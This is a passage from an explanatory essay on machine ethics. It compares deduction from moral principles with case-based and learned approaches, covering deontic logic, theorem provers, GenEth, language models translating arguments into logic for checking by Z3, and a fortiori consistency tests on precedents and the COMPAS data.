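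| 1 | For every act x, (Breaks(x) ∧ Gain(x)) → F(x) | The rule |
| 2 | Breaks(s) | Fact: Sam breaks a promise |
| 3 | Gain(s) | Fact: he does it for gain |
| 4 | (Breaks(s) ∧ Gain(s)) → F(s) | Line 1, applied to s |
| 5 | Breaks(s) ∧ Gain(s) | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 6 | F(s) | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | ¬P(s) | Line 6 and the definitions of F and P |

Only line 7 uses deontic logic. The other steps would be the same in an argument about which parcels need extra postage.

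Suppose we learn that the railing was about to give way, and that mending it prevented an injury. We can add Prevents(s) to the facts, but the seven lines remain a valid proof that Sam acted impermissibly. Ordinary deduction is monotonic, which means adding premises never removes a conclusion.

Adding the rule "breaking a promise is permissible whenever it prevents an injury" makes things worse, because we can then prove both F(s) and ¬F(s). In ordinary logic, contradictory premises imply every statement. For example, F(s) implies that either F(s) is true or the landlord must sell the building. Since ¬F(s) rules out the first option, it follows that the landlord must sell the building.

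We could write the exception into the original rule, so that the rule covers only acts that break a promise for gain and do not prevent an injury. This blocks the verdict on Sam. But we then couldn't condemn anyone else for breaking a promise for gain without first establishing that the act prevented no injury.

### Withdrawing the verdict

In defeasible logic, new information can defeat a conclusion. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter proposed an influential version in 1980, which Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, build on. Its default rules have three parts. For Sam's case they could be:

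- Prerequisite: Breaks(x) ∧ Gain(x)
- Justification: ¬Prevents(x)
- Conclusion: F(x)

We may draw the conclusion if we have established the prerequisite and nothing we know contradicts the justification. Before we hear about the loose railing, we conclude F(s). Afterwards, we know Prevents(s), which contradicts the justification, so we withdraw F(s) and have no verdict on Sam. To conclude that he acted permissibly, we need another rule, such as one that normally permits breaking a promise to prevent an injury.

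If neither default rule mentions the factor in the other, both can apply to Sam, and the verdict depends on which we use first. Some logicians therefore rank the rules. Defeasible logic can record a ranking but gives no way to choose one, so whoever ranks the rules has to decide whether preventing an injury outweighs making money, which cases A, B and C left open.

Olson and colleagues rank instructions by time. They prove that if someone says you must help cook on Mondays, and later says you must not help cook in the mornings, the later instruction prevails on Monday mornings. This is a sensible way to follow one person's changing wishes. But if we applied it to moral principles, the verdict on Sam would depend on which principle somebody stated last.

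How a program handles missing information can also change a verdict. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate a rule for a nursing-home robot into logic. The robot should open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it should refuse and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them. In ordinary logic this becomes three rules:

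- asked ∧ dressed → open
- asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬distressed → keep closed and explain
- asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ distressed → open

If the robot's camera fails and its only information is that the user asked, none of these rules gives it an obligation. Troquard and colleagues also write the rule in Prolog, a programming language that treats whatever it cannot prove as false. That program would treat the user as neither dressed nor distressed and keep the curtains closed. This seems the safer mistake, but the same failure would have opened the curtains if the programmers had used "undressed" as their basic term instead of "dressed".

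### Provers for robots and ethical theories

A theorem prover is a program that searches for derivations like the one about Sam. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that a robot should act only if a prover can show that the act is permissible in a deontic logic that people have chosen. The designers select an ethical code, which may combine rules from different theories, such as a utilitarian rule for painkiller doses and a duty-based one for mercy killing. They translate the code into logic, then add general truths about time and action and local facts such as a hospital's floor plan. When the logic cannot settle a question, a person takes over.

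Bringsjord and colleagues set their demonstration in an intensive care unit, where a robot could end a patient's life. They argue that good results on test cases are a poor basis for trusting such a machine, because it can pass every test and still fail later. Delphi's answer on genocide supports this argument. But a robot that acts only on proof will do nothing when it finds none, and doing nothing can also kill a patient. They therefore add a second condition, that robots perform every relevant act the code requires, as far as conflicts allow.

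Researchers don't always need a special prover for deontic logic. *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015) translates standard deontic logic into a form that Hyper, an existing first-order prover, can handle, and applies the method to a small ethical code. More ambitious projects use Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant for higher-order logic in which users can define and combine other logics.

In *Normative Reasoning with Expressive Logic Combinations*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe using Isabelle to examine the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that all agents must accept that every agent has rights to freedom and well-being, or else contradict themselves. They encoded his theory and reconstructed the argument, and the provers helped reveal hidden issues in it. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) presents the project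 more fully. Using a prover this way is helpful even to someone who rejects Gewirth's conclusion, because it shows which assumptions the argument needs.

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) makes Kant's categorical imperative an axiom of a logic with conditional obligation. The author listed properties that a Kantian theory should have, and the theorem prover Isabelle searched for a proof of each one or for a countermodel, a situation in which the axioms hold but the property does not. The system also produced solutions to two ethical dilemmas and could list the facts used in each proof. Success on these tests is evidence that the system represents Kant's theory faithfully, but not that the theory is right.

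### Moral principles with observed facts

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) hold, like Delphi's critics, that no "ought" follows from facts about people's opinions alone, so the principles must come from ethical theory. In their approach, machine learning can then supply the facts needed to apply those principles.

They start from an action plan, which consists of an agent's reasons, C, and the act those reasons are supposed to justify, A. The generalization principle requires that the agent could rationally believe the plan would still work if everyone adopted it. In symbols, with "Poss" for "it is physically possible that":

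◇ₐ Poss(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

Here ◇ₐ means "agent a can rationally believe that", and C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) means that x takes reasons C to justify act A. The formula is therefore true if a can rationally believe that everyone has a's plan while a's reasons still apply and a still acts on them.

Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because they want it and can get away with it. If everyone stole in those circumstances, shops would add security and the thief could no longer get away with it, so the plan fails. An ambulance driver's plan to use the siren on every trip, just to arrive sooner, fails if other drivers would learn to ignore sirens. Whether shops or drivers would react this way is a factual question that researchers could investigate by asking them.

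The test's result depends on how someone states their reasons. If Sam's only reason is that mending the railing pays £200, he passes, since the job could still pay £200 even if everyone broke promises for money. If his reasons include the fact that his neighbour accepted his promise, he fails, because nobody would accept promises in such a world. Kim and colleagues say that a plan should contain the most general conditions the agent thinks justify the act, but an agent could still omit an awkward one.

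Kim and colleagues add principles about utility and respect for other people's plans. In one of their examples, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows closely. They conclude that the driver in front must brake. That driver can rationally believe that braking might leave the other driver unhurt, even if this is unlikely, but cannot rationally believe that driving on would leave the pedestrian unhurt. This test ignores how likely or serious a rear collision would be, which is hard to accept if the vehicle behind might be a full minibus.

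These arguments are written in logical notation, but a theorem prover did not produce them. Kim and colleagues say they use the notation for precision and do not define a deductive system. Each principle states only a necessary condition, so an act can pass one of the tests and still be impermissible.

### GenEth

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson combine rules with cases. Their paper *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015) describes GenEth, a program that learns a principle from cases on which ethicists agree. A machine can then apply the principle deductively.

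In one example, a car must decide whether to take control from its driver. GenEth scores each option on five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm. Suppose the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. Leaving the driver in control scores (0, 0, 1, −1, 1), and taking control scores (0, 0, −1, 1, −1). The right choice is to leave the driver in control, so GenEth stores the difference, (0, 0, 2, −2, 2).

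The program begins with a principle that makes every option as good as every other. It then adds conditions until the principle favours the right option in every case and never the wrong one, a technique known as inductive logic programming. Six cases produced a principle on which one option is preferable to another if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It is at least 1 point better at staying in lane.
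- It is at least 1 point better at preventing collisions.
- It is at least 1 point better at preventing imminent harm.
- It is at least 1 point better at keeping to the speed limit, and no more than 1 point worse at preventing imminent harm.
- It is no more than 1 point worse on any duty except preventing collisions.

The principle gives the right answer in all six cases, but it is easy to construct another where it fails. In one such case, the driver has left the lane to avoid a child, and taking control would steer the car back into the lane and hit the child. The first condition makes taking control preferable because it is better at staying in lane, while the third makes leaving the driver in control preferable because it is better at preventing harm. Under GenEth's definitions, the two options are therefore equally good.

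Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything and expect more cases to refine the principle. An advantage of their method is that we can find failures like this one by reading the conditions, without putting a car on the road.

GenEth can also detect contradictions among the verdicts it learns from. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, and both verdicts are correct, then the description is missing a relevant difference between them. The ethicist must add a feature or use a finer scale for an existing one.

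Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, apply the method to a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. If a patient refuses, the robot must decide whether to notify an overseer. One condition of the learned principle favours notifying if doing so is at least 1 point better at preventing harm, and another if it is at least 3 points better at providing a benefit. The Andersons put a prototype on Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each condition can be traced to the cases it was learned from, so the robot's users can ask for those cases as precedents, as well as for the rule.

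Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that a system built on intuitions must deal with conflicts between them. In their later paper with Donaldson, they add that professional ethicists are as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as other people. The Andersons say machines should not make decisions where ethicists have reached no consensus, but this doesn't help when ethicists agree because they share a bias. Hooker and Kim's principles also need a defence, and a reader who criticises them because the braking argument seems to ignore something important is relying on an intuition.

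### Language models that translate into logic

In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues expected machines to remain unable to work directly with ordinary language for the foreseeable future. Researchers now use language models to translate moral text into logic, and a separate program checks the result.

Farjami and colleagues tested this on 103 short arguments, many of them from bioethics. In one, a patient refuses a simple, life-saving treatment while severely confused by a fever. Respect for autonomy is normally a reason not to treat, but this refusal does not express an autonomous decision, so the reason is undercut, meaning it no longer counts. A language model translated each argument, and Isabelle tried to prove the verdict. If the proof failed, the model received the failed step and could revise the explanation, up to three times. The best combination, the older model GPT-4o with the logic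 KD, produced a valid explanation for 77.67% of the arguments.

That figure is weak evidence that the verdicts were right. When the proof about the feverish patient failed in KD, GPT-4o proposed the new premise that if the life-saving benefit is the primary consideration and the reason against treatment is undercut, you ought to treat. This premise is very close to the verdict. With enough freedom to add premises, a model could support the opposite verdict just as validly.

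Other projects use Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had a language model extract moral dilemmas from four literary classics and encode each as a situation and two duties. Z3 then checked that either duty could be met in that situation, but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. For these, Z3 proved that the encoded duties conflict, but the encoding could have left out a compromise that was possible in the original work.

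Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, applied Z3 to 600 heavily disputed posts from the Reddit forum that Sachdeva and van Nuenen used. GPT-5.1 recorded whether each comment attributed harm, intent, empathy and an apology to the poster, and rated the quality of the comment's reasoning. Z3 then looked for the four answers that conflicted least with the highly rated comments, and a fixed table turned those answers into a verdict. For example, intentional harm always put the poster in the wrong. The system's verdict differed from the forum's on 62% of the posts, and human reviewers agreed with the system 86% of the time.

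Z3 contributes less here than it appears to. Munir and colleagues included no constraint linking one question to another, so the best solution is the weighted majority answer to each question. "Harm" in the table also means unjustified harm, so the main moral judgment comes before any deduction. And if the poster caused harm by accident and showed neither empathy nor remorse, the table's verdict is that everyone involved is to blame, although none of the four questions concerns the conduct of anyone but the poster.

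Contracts offer a cleaner test of translation than moral questions do, because it is easier to settle what a clause implies than what is right. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) began with examples in which people had judged whether a contract clause supported a statement. Under a strict logical definition, 71 examples changed from "supported" to "neither supported nor contradicted". For instance, one clause covers information disclosed in any form, but concluding that this includes speech requires a further assumption. The researchers then had five language models translate clauses into logic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 83.0% of the time when it evaluated the formulas itself, and 74.5% when Z3 evaluated them.

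The other four models also scored higher than Z3 did on their translations. But Wang and colleagues found that the models often gave answers that did not follow from the formulas, because they had filled gaps with unstated assumptions. A user might prefer the model for getting the right answer but should prefer Z3 for learning why it is right. Wang and colleagues identify translation as the main bottleneck.

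### What a valid proof guarantees

A proof is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, which is what Z3 checks. The proof therefore guarantees that Sam acted impermissibly if the rule about promises and the two facts about him are true, and no number of successful test cases gives a guarantee this strong.

However, the proof guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true, and it cannot establish that they are. We could try to derive the rule about promises from a deeper principle, but that derivation would have premises too. As with the verdict on case A, someone who is certain that Sam did nothing wrong can reject the rule instead of accepting the conclusion.

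The proof also cannot show that its symbols describe the case correctly. A prover treats "Gain" as a label, and the seven lines would still be valid if it meant "on a Saturday". We use it to mean that Sam broke his promise for gain, which is a claim about his motive. If he took the job to protect whoever used the balcony, and would have done it for nothing, then line 3 is false even though he was paid £200. Most people would recognise one motive or the other from what Sam said and did, so the deduction starts from a judgment that may rest on pattern recognition.

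### Comparing the two routes

| | Deduction from principles | Pattern recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | True premises ensure a true verdict | A success rate on the cases tested |
| Traceability | Anyone can inspect each premise and step | Users can look up a nearest case, but a network's weights are hard to interpret |
| Coverage | No verdict where the rules and facts are insufficient | A verdict on almost any input, however unfamiliar |
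| Cost of computation | Finding a proof can take very long | Training is expensive, but each verdict usually takes a predictable amount of work |
| Dependence on correct premises | A false rule can spoil every verdict derived from it | Bad labels or a skewed choice of cases can spoil verdicts, and the cause is harder to find |
| General terms and concrete facts | Someone must decide whether a term such as "for gain" applies | The system responds to the description directly, but perhaps to the wrong features |

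The difference in coverage can favour either route. Delphi would answer anything, including questions it handled badly, whereas a prover with no relevant rule would have returned nothing. A nearest-case program can also decline to answer if it has a limit on how distant the nearest case may be.

How long deduction takes depends on the logic. Troquard and colleagues show that deciding whether a set of rules like the one about curtains implies an obligation is coNP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every set. The problem becomes easy if the rules take a restricted form, and a robot with a few dozen rules is unlikely to have trouble anyway. In first-order logic, a search for a proof may never end if none exists.

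Many practical systems will combine the two routes: a network will recognise the facts and a prover will derive the verdict. Such a system is only as reliable as its account of the facts. If a robot's camera is right 95% of the time about whether a user is dressed, and independently right 95% of the time about whether they are distressed, it will get both facts right only about 90% of the time, however carefully someone has verified the rule about the curtains.

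## Turning the logical standards into tests

We can check a nearest-case program or a neural network by comparing its verdicts with one another, even though it produces no proof to inspect. To do that, we need to know which combinations of verdicts would be mistakes, and philosophers have proposed four standards that could help. In the table, F(x) means that act x is impermissible and O(a) means that act a is required.

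| Standard | Statement | What would violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-contradiction among obligations | O(a) and O(¬a) are never both true | A system classifies keeping a promise as required, and breaking it as required too |
| Supervenience | If x and y share all their non-moral properties, F(x) is true exactly when F(y) is | Different verdicts on two acts with no non-moral difference between them |
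| Universalizability | Anyone who judges F(x) must judge F(y) for every relevantly similar act y | A judge condemns one act and excuses a relevantly similar one |
| Transitive ranking | If x is worse than y, and y is worse than z, then x is worse than z | A system ranks x worse than y, y worse than z, and z worse than x |

Ordinary logic rules out only affirming and denying the same verdict, such as calling Sam's act both impermissible and not impermissible. Each standard in the table depends on a further claim about obligation or the meaning of moral words, and each standard has critics.

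Supervenience, the principle that two cases can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way, has the fewest critics. The philosopher R. M. Hare argued in 1952 that this principle follows from what moral words mean. If St Francis was a good man, another man who behaved in exactly the same way in the same circumstances must have been good too. Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 2009 that the principle has many versions, and that no version is common ground for every theory of ethics.

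Universalizability concerns what else a person must accept when making a moral judgment. In Hare's best-known example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. If B thinks he ought to have A imprisoned, he must accept that C ought to have him imprisoned, unless he can find a relevant difference. B can't cite the fact that he is B, because Hare excluded references to particular individuals. Peter Winch objected in 1965 with the example of Captain Vere in Melville's *Billy Budd*, who condemns a sailor he thinks morally innocent. Winch believed he could not have condemned the sailor himself, but he did not think Vere had acted wrongly. A defender of Hare could treat the difference between Winch's character and Vere's as relevant, but that makes the standard harder to violate.

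Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued against transitivity using a sequence of pains. It starts with a year of torture, moves to a slightly milder pain lasting much longer, and continues down to a mild headache lasting millions of years. Each step seems to make things worse, but many people don't think the headache is worse than the torture. John Broome answers that "worse than" is a comparative like "heavier than", and all comparatives are transitive, so one of these intuitions must be mistaken.

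A test of transitivity needs a baseline. Three acts can be paired in three ways, which gives eight possible patterns of answers, and two of these are cycles. Random answers would therefore produce a cycle for a quarter of triples. Cycles never occur if a system gives each act a score and compares the scores, even if the scores are absurd.

### Can obligations conflict?

Suppose a man has promised two friends to meet each of them at noon, in different towns. The following four claims cannot all be true:

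1. He ought to meet the first friend, and he ought to meet the second.
2. Anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both.
3. He cannot meet both friends.
4. Nobody ought to do what they cannot do.

Bernard Williams argued in 1965 that obligations sometimes conflict, and he gave up the second claim. Anyone who uses the deontic logic KD would have to give up more. Meeting the second friend entails not meeting the first, so in KD a person who ought to meet the second ought not to meet the first. Meeting the first friend is then both required and impermissible, which contradicts KD's axiom that whatever is required is permissible.

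Williams's main evidence was regret. We drop a belief once we discover that it is false, but when we act on one of two conflicting obligations, the other still troubles us, even if we are sure that we chose correctly. This is real evidence, but the regret has other explanations. Ross thought that an outweighed promise still counts, which would account for the regret without a second all-things-considered obligation. People can also feel terrible about things they had no obligation to avoid, like the lorry driver Williams later described, who kills a child through no fault of his own.

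Ruth Barcan Marcus defended dilemmas in 1980 by asking what makes a set of rules consistent. She imagined a card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The rules conflict if one player turns up a red ace and the other a black two, but Marcus argued that they are still consistent because in some possible games no such pair comes up. Moral principles could likewise be consistent and still lead to a dilemma in unlucky circumstances, such as when someone can save either of two identical twins but not both. No ranking of principles can settle which twin to save, since the same principles apply equally to each. An opponent can reply that the rescuer has only one obligation, to save one twin or the other.

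We can design a test without resolving this dispute. A system that classifies an act as both required and not required has made a mistake on anyone's view. If it classifies both keeping and breaking the same promise as required, we should record a conflict and examine the case. Williams and Marcus could accept conflicting requirements in the case of the twins, but such a conflict would be strange in the case of a missed lunch.

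### What agreement with people can establish

In 1740 David Hume complained that moral writers move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how. Philosophers usually take him to mean that purely factual premises never entail a moral conclusion.

In 1960, Arthur Prior offered a counterexample, a valid inference from a fact to a sentence containing "ought". From "tea-drinking is common in England", it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Charles Pigden answered that the inference would remain valid if we replaced "ought to be shot" with any other phrase, such as "own a bicycle". The premise therefore doesn't support any particular claim about what ought to happen.

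Talat and colleagues base their objection to Delphi on this gap. Even if we accurately predict that annotators would condemn Sam's act, we need another premise to conclude that he acted impermissibly, such as "acts that these annotators condemn are usually impermissible". That premise may well be true, but it is a moral claim that collecting more labels cannot prove.

Consistency tests can count against such a premise. If the annotators contradict one another about Sam, at least one of them is wrong, even if we don't know which. But passing the tests is only weak evidence that the annotators are right. A judge who called every permissible act impermissible, and vice versa, would be wrong every time, yet her verdicts would satisfy supervenience and universalizability if the correct verdicts do.

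### Why the obvious tests are too weak

A deterministic classifier automatically satisfies supervenience over its own inputs, because it always gives the same output for the same input. Even a program that condemns an act whenever its description has an odd number of letters would pass. A language model that chooses its words partly at random may fail, but its developers could make it pass without improving its verdicts, by having it always choose the most probable word.

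We can make the test harder by describing the same case in two ways. The odd-letters program would often fail this version. But someone has to judge that the two descriptions present the same case, and a small change in wording can alter the facts. "She left without him" and "she abandoned him" may describe one event, but the second suggests that he needed her.

Descriptions that omit too much cause the opposite problem. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)* (2021) points out that a crude representation can make distinct cases look the same, so their outcomes seem incoherent. If we described cases only by the four factors of the promise example, someone who was stricter about promises to children than about promises to banks would look inconsistent, although she might have a good reason for the difference.

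Universalizability is even easier to satisfy. A judge who condemns Alice for breaking a promise but excuses Bob for doing the same could say that Bob broke his on a Tuesday. Hare's ban on names doesn't exclude this, or even a description that fits only Bob, as long as it doesn't name him. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Caputo cites, observed that any two cases are alike and unlike in infinitely many ways. Universalizability therefore excludes nothing until someone specifies which differences are relevant.

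Dancy uses this point to defend particularism. If I think an act was wrong because it broke a promise, I am not committed to condemning the next broken promise, since some other feature of that case may defeat the reason. We could add the absence of that feature to the description, but we would have to do the same for every other possible defeater. If we continue until no further feature could make a difference, we have described the whole case. The resulting principle covers only exact duplicates, which hardly ever occur.

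A generalist can reply that a judge takes on a commitment whenever she explains why two cases differ. If she excuses Bob for breaking a promise because it was Tuesday, we can ask her about Carol, who also broke a promise on a Tuesday. If she condemns Carol, she needs another explanation, which we can test the same way. Repeated questions like these usually expose a bad explanation, such as the Tuesday one. But the reply does not refute Dancy, who agrees that people should be able to explain why they treat two cases differently. He denies only that these explanations must add up to a finite set of principles.

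Both sides can therefore accept a test that uses many verdicts instead of one pair. To run it on a computer, we have to list the relevant factors in advance.

### The a fortiori constraint

The a fortiori constraint also requires us to state which verdict each factor favours, but we don't have to decide how much any factor weighs. The philosopher John Horty developed a precise version for legal precedents, called the result model. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, gives the definition. A new case is at least as strong for a verdict as a decided one if it meets two conditions:

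- It has every factor in the decided case that favours the verdict.
- It has no factor against the verdict that the decided case lacks.

If we write D₊ and D₋ for the factors for and against the verdict in the decided case, and N₊ and N₋ for those in the new case, the conditions are:

D₊ ⊆ N₊ and N₋ ⊆ D₋

The new case must then receive the same verdict as the decided one.

The nearest-case program misjudged case X, in which the promise-breaker makes money (w2) and causes a serious loss (w1). It copied the permissible verdict from A. But X differs from B, which was impermissible, only in lacking a timely warning and adding a serious loss. Both differences make X worse than B, so X must be impermissible too. The program counted both differences as evidence that B was a poor match. It also treated X as close to A, although X lacks the prevented injury that justified breaking the promise in A.

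The table applies the constraint to all 16 possible cases. The letters in brackets are the precedents that determine the verdict.

| | Neither w1 nor w2 | w1 only (serious loss) | w2 only (gain) | w1 and w2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither p1 nor p2 | Open | Open | Impermissible (B) | Impermissible (B): case X |
| p1 only (prevents an injury) | Permissible (A) | Permissible: case A | Open | Open: case D |
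| p2 only (warning in time) | Permissible: case C | Open | Impermissible: case B | Impermissible (B) |
| p1 and p2 | Permissible (A, C) | Permissible (A) | Open: case E | Open |

The precedents settle nine cases, and X is the only one of them that the nearest-case program got wrong. They don't settle case D, in which the promise-breaker prevents an injury, causes a serious loss and makes money. Nobody made money in case A, nobody prevented an injury in case B, and D lacks the warning in case C. A judge can therefore decide D either way without contradicting any of the three.

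A case base is consistent if its precedents never require opposite verdicts on the same case. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) proves that we can test this without going through every possible case. We only need to check whether any stored case should have received the opposite verdict because of another stored case. Cases A, B and C pass this test, but the collection would fail if we stored X as permissible. X has both factors against permissibility and neither in its favour, so every other case is at least as strong for "permissible". We would therefore have to permit all 16 possible cases, including B.

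Many cases will remain open if there are few precedents. A master's thesis, *Combining A Fortiori Reasoning and a Similarity Measure in Case-Based Reasoning*, adds a measure of similarity to address this. But suppose we use the nearest-case program only for the open cases in the promise example. Someone who prevents an injury and makes money is nearest to B, so the program would classify the act as impermissible. Case D adds a serious loss to the same facts, but it is nearest to A, so the program would classify it as permissible. The two verdicts violate the a fortiori constraint. We could avoid this by storing each new verdict as a precedent, but then the verdicts would depend on which case came first.

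### Recording the reason

The result model ignores why a judge reached a verdict. Horty's reason model stores the reason too, as a set of factors that all favour the verdict. The decision then ranks that reason above whatever opposed it. As Mullins defines the ranking, if a judge decided a case because of reason R, then:

V outranks U whenever V contains R and U contains only opposing factors present in that case

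Here V and U are sets of factors that favour opposite verdicts. A case base is inconsistent if two such sets outrank each other, and a new decision is allowed only if it keeps the case base consistent.

In A, B and C, only one factor favours the verdict, so it must have been the reason, and the two models agree. In E, the promise-breaker makes money but also prevents an injury and gives warning in time, so two factors favour ruling the act permissible. Suppose a judge rules it permissible because it prevented an injury. Under the reason model, preventing an injury now outranks making money, so someone who prevents an injury and makes money without giving warning also acts permissibly. Under the result model, that case remains open because it lacks the warning given in E.

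If the judge had permitted the act in E because of the warning, her decision would have been inconsistent. It would rank a warning above making money, and B already ranks making money above a warning. With the reason model, we can therefore detect a bad reason even when the verdict itself is allowed.

Case D is still open after E. Preventing an injury outranks a serious loss (from A) and outranks making money (from E), but it might not outrank the two together. If the next judge follows the reason in E and permits the act in D as well, preventing an injury will outrank every combination of opposing factors in the example, so nobody who prevents an injury can be condemned. Horty and Trevor Bench-Capon noted in 2012 that simply following a precedent's rule can change the law in this way.

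A judge who dislikes a precedent can look for a factor that the earlier case lacked. Mullins imagines a court that allowed an airline to refuse a passenger's crocodile because it posed a risk to safety or hygiene, even though it was on a leash. Another passenger then wants to bring a leashed dog that poses a similar risk. The leash cannot justify a ruling for this passenger, because the court has already decided that the risk outweighs it. But the court can rule for the passenger because the dog is an assistance animal, which the crocodile was not.

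Courts also avoid precedents by reinterpreting them. A later judge might claim that the act in E was permissible only because it prevented an injury and there was a warning, even though the first judge mentioned only the injury. Mullins shows that if judges may always do this, the reason model reduces to the result model, and the stated reasons no longer constrain anyone. He recommends treating reinterpretation as a limited form of overruling. Similarly, a stated reason for a moral verdict is useful as a test only if the judge cannot quietly add to it afterwards.

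### When precedents conflict

Real collections of decisions are often inconsistent. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example about trade secrets. In the first case, the owner of a secret had protected it but had also disclosed it to outsiders, and the product could be reverse-engineered. The owner won. In the second, the owner had protected the secret, the product could be reverse-engineered, and the defendant had obtained the secret by deception. This owner lost, despite having a stronger case than the first owner. In a third case with all these factors, the first decision would require a ruling for the owner, and the second would require a ruling for the defendant.

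Lawyers can settle such conflicts by looking beyond the facts. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, models how common-law courts do this. A judge first excludes decisions that come from courts with no authority over hers, have since been overruled, or were made in ignorance of a binding precedent. If the remaining decisions still conflict, she follows the most recent one from the highest court.

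No court has the final say on moral questions, but parts of this method carry over. We could prefer a verdict someone reached after careful discussion to one they gave in a few seconds, and discard a verdict if the person who gave it did not know an important fact. Preferring the most recent verdict is harder to justify, unless people learned something after the earlier one.

Ilaria Canavotto studies what to do when a conflict remains (in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, edited by Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, 2023). Her first example is a teacher who gives Ann extra time for homework because of a week-long conference, then refuses Bob, who will be at a conference for two days. If the teacher's past decisions already conflict, no future decision can make them consistent, so requiring consistency would forbid every option. Canavotto develops Horty's suggestion that a new decision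 need only avoid creating new inconsistencies. A verdict is then obligatory if at least one precedent supports it and none supports the opposite. If precedents support both verdicts, or neither, the judge may choose either one.

Unlike ordinary logic, this rule keeps a conflict from spreading. Suppose we inherit a second decision on the facts of case A, this time "impermissible". The two decisions support opposite verdicts on those facts, so a judge may choose either. But preventing an injury without causing a loss is still permissible, because only the original decision on A applies to it.

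Under Canavotto's rule, obligations never conflict, even when the precedents do. She acknowledges that this is because the model defines obligations to be consistent, so it is no argument against Williams and Marcus. Her rule also specifies only what the precedents allow a judge to decide. One of the two decisions about case A may have been wrong, and someone should review both before a third person has to rely on either.

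Programmers often use cruder methods. In *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023) compared three ways of handling cases with the same description but opposite outcomes, using programs that predicted whether people accused of crimes would reoffend. One program's average accuracy was 49.1% when they kept the conflicting cases, 57.3% when they removed them, and 64.1% when they used the most common outcome. Going with the majority is sensible for predicting what will probably happen but, as with Delphi's annotators, less reliable for judging what is right.

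### Testing real data and trained classifiers

Many factors come in degrees. A loss can be £5 or £5,000, and a warning can come a week or an hour in advance. Van Woerkom's team handles this by ordering the values of each factor. For example, they assume that younger people and people with more previous offences are more likely to reoffend. If someone aged 30 with five previous offences counts as high risk, then someone aged 24 with ten must also count as high risk.

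They tested this on data about people whom US authorities had assessed with COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The data recorded whether each person reoffended within two years. Only 473 of the 5,873 records, or 8%, were consistent. A few outliers caused most of the inconsistency. They included a 23-year-old man with 11 previous offences who did not reoffend and a 49-year-old woman with none who did. When the researchers kept only age and previous offences, and replaced the real outcomes with the verdicts of a simple rule, the data became fully consistent.

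The result makes sense because reoffending is not a decision, so a woman who reoffends against the odds doesn't oblige anyone else to do the same. But it shows that a consistency score is easy to misread, since a single bad verdict on an extreme case can make thousands of sensible verdicts count as inconsistent. It would be more informative to report the smallest number of cases we would have to remove to make the rest consistent, which a standard matching algorithm can calculate. If we added X as permissible to the promise example, that number would be one, because removing either X or B would be enough. We couldn't tell from the calculation which one to remove.

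In a second study, *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) examined the program's own outputs. Its risk scores seemed almost entirely inconsistent, and only 0% to 7% of them passed when the researchers chose the order of the values by hand. They think the most likely cause is missing information. COMPAS also uses facts, such as drug problems and employment, that the journalists who published the data could not obtain. Two people who look the same in the published data may therefore have differed considerably in the data COMPAS used.

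COMPAS also recommends how closely to supervise each person, mainly on the basis of its risk scores, so the researchers had the main inputs. The recommendations were 84% consistent with the original scores and 100% consistent with the same scores converted to a scale from 1 to 10. A correct conversion cannot raise consistency, because it preserves every comparison between two people and may add more by creating ties. The researchers found that the conversion in the data was faulty. For example, a raw score of 0.14 had become a 7, while a lower score of 0.11 had become an 8. They say nobody seems to have noticed this before, although many people had studied the data. An inconsistency may therefore come from the description, the data entry or the verdicts, and we have to look at individual cases to find out which.

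The same constraint can test a trained classifier without any precedents. If the classifier gives a verdict on one case, it must give the same verdict on every case that is at least as strong for that verdict. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) calls this property two-way monotonicity and proves that a case base is consistent exactly when some classifier with the property could reproduce all its decisions. Di Florio and colleagues hope to build on this work to check programs that predict court decisions, but their contribution so far is theoretical.

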